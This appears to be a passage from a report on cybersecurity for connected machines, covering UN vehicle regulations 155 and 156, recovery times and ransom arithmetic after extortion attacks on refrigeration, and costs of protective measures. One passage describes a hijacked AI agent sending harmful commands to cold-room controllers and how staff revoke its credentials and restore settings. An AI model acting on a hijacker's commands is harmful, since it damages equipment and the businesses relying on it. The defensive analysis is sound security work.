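Carmakers have legal security duties that makers of household robots mostly lack. Two United Nations regulations cover the security of vehicles and of their software updates. INCIBE-CERT (2024), part of Spain's national cybersecurity agency, says carmakers must comply with both to get a vehicle approved in the EU and in other countries that have adopted the rules.

Regulation 155 requires a vehicle maker to run a certified system for managing cyber risks and to show, before approval, that it has protected each type of vehicle. According to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*, the regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026. The maker must also show that it manages risks from its suppliers, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating* by the Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK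 body that approves vehicles. Suppliers matter because an attacker may find it easier to break into the company that makes a car's communications unit than into the carmaker.

Regulation 156 covers updates made over the air or in a workshop, according to itemis' *UNECE R156*. A maker has to record the purpose of each update, which systems it may affect and how the maker tested it, according to Zastrow (2021), a presentation for the carmaker Stellantis. The maker must also protect the delivery of updates and ensure that they are genuine and unaltered (Intecs Solutions, 2021). For updates over the air, the car needs enough power to finish the installation and must be able to return to the earlier version if the installation fails. *UNECE R156* adds that the car must be in a safe state during the update and that a failed update must not leave it unusable.

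These rules would make some fleet-wide attacks harder, but the maker's account would still be a weak point. The duty to restore the earlier version after a failed update might not help if attackers sign an update with the maker's key and it installs correctly, because that update has not failed. The rules also concern what the maker can do, so a car-sharing company with 2,000 disabled cars would still depend on the maker to release them.

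The requirement also applies only to new vehicles, which leaves out most of the cars already on the road. The United States has not adopted it and relies on its own safety standards, as Automotive World's *Does the US approach to cyber security make WP.29 redundant* notes. Countries are also revising Regulation 156, and makers may have to change their update systems, according to a proposal accompanied by British comments recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025).

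### Recovery as a defence against extortion

Reported recovery times range from hours to weeks. In Athens, attackers set a butcher's refrigeration unit to 150°C, and a technician took about two hours to regain control, according to James. The owner said the meat was unharmed. In Lviv, the heating company needed almost two days to restore more than 600 buildings. Jaguar Land Rover was down for about five weeks after an attack on its office systems. The butcher had one machine, which still worked, whereas the carmaker had to make sure a whole network was safe before relying on its orders and records again.

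In an extortion attempt, the recovery time largely determines V, the loss that only the attacker's cooperation can avert. Suppose the fish wholesaler has eight cold rooms. An intruder turns off the cooling, locks the staff out of the controllers and demands a ransom to return control. The wholesaler can save the fish by hiring refrigerated lorries at $5,000 a day per room, or $40,000 a day in total.

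If new controllers take three days to arrive, the lorries cost $120,000, which is V if the attacker would return control at once. With spare controllers and a copy of the settings on hand, the work might take one day, and V falls to $40,000. If the staff can run the cooling by hand, the wholesaler needs no lorries. Keeping two people on duty day and night for three days, at $30 an hour each, costs 2 × 72 × $30 = $4,320. In this example, a manual switch and staff who can use it reduce the possible ransom more than spare controllers do.

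Those people need practice. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it. They recommend training people to check an AI system's output against other evidence, including separate sensors and their own senses. An older CISA list, *Critical Questions and Considerations for Cold Chain Storage and Dry Ice Operations*, includes questions about when a company last tested its recovery, what the results were and who would carry it out. A wholesaler that cannot answer these questions probably does not know its V.

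The copy of the settings has to be offline, because an intruder who can change a controller may also be able to change a backup on the same network. It should include the temperature limits and alarm levels as well as the targets. The wholesaler should keep several dated copies, since last night's backup may already contain the attacker's changes.

Staff should cancel a hijacked agent's credentials before they repair anything, or the hijacker can undo their work. As with the disabled cars, cutting off the agent does not reverse its harmful commands, so staff also have to restore the saved settings on each machine and check the result with a separate thermometer. CISA and its partners advise giving an AI system its own identity in the logs, distinct from people and other machines, which makes it much quicker to find what the agent changed. If the agent also has its own credentials, the company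 can cancel them without locking out the technicians.

### Objections

Many owners have equipment that is too old for some of these measures. CISA and its partners acknowledge that older industrial systems often lack standard data formats and the computing capacity that AI needs. An old controller may also be unable to check a signature. Official advice is to replace a controller once its maker ends support. An owner who can't afford a replacement can still put a firewall in front of the controller and add a separate thermostat. Both work with equipment of any age.

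Whether the cost is worthwhile depends on the owner. The October attack hit about 7 per cent of French supermarkets, and the two stores in Haguenau lost an average of €135,000 of goods. A similar store facing the same risk every year would have an expected loss of 0.07 × €135,000, or about €9,450 a year. A butcher near Antwerp lost about €15,000 of meat in November, and at the same risk the expected loss would be €1,050 a year. A separate alarm for a few hundred euros would make sense for both. A new €10,000 control system might make sense for the supermarket but would be hard to justify for the butcher on these grounds alone. The 7 per cent comes from a single exceptional night, though, so the true yearly risk may be much lower.

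Protections can also make the agent less useful. A one-way link keeps it from adjusting anything, and requiring a person to approve every change removes much of the benefit of automation. The loss may be smaller than it seems, since the wholesaler's agent can still save electricity between −25 and −18°C. With a one-way link, shops could still send out the temperature records that food safety rules require, but they would lose remote repairs.

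Protective shutdowns can themselves do harm. Turning off a water heater is safe, but turning off a freezer full of blood plasma or a heating system in winter is not, so engineers have to choose the safe state for each machine. Even a shutdown that prevents an accident causes an outage, which is the kind of disruption that extortion victims pay to end.

False alarms make this worse if they trigger shutdowns automatically. CISA and its partners warn that an AI system's false alarms can cause needless downtime and distract operators, and they advise owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real problems. Suppose a company monitors 1,000 freezers with software that raises one false alarm per freezer every 200 days, or five a day in total. In a year with one real attack, automatic shutdowns would needlessly interrupt cooling 1,825 times. The company would do better to send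 those alarms to a person and reserve automatic action for enforcing simple physical limits, such as by cutting power to a heater that is too hot.
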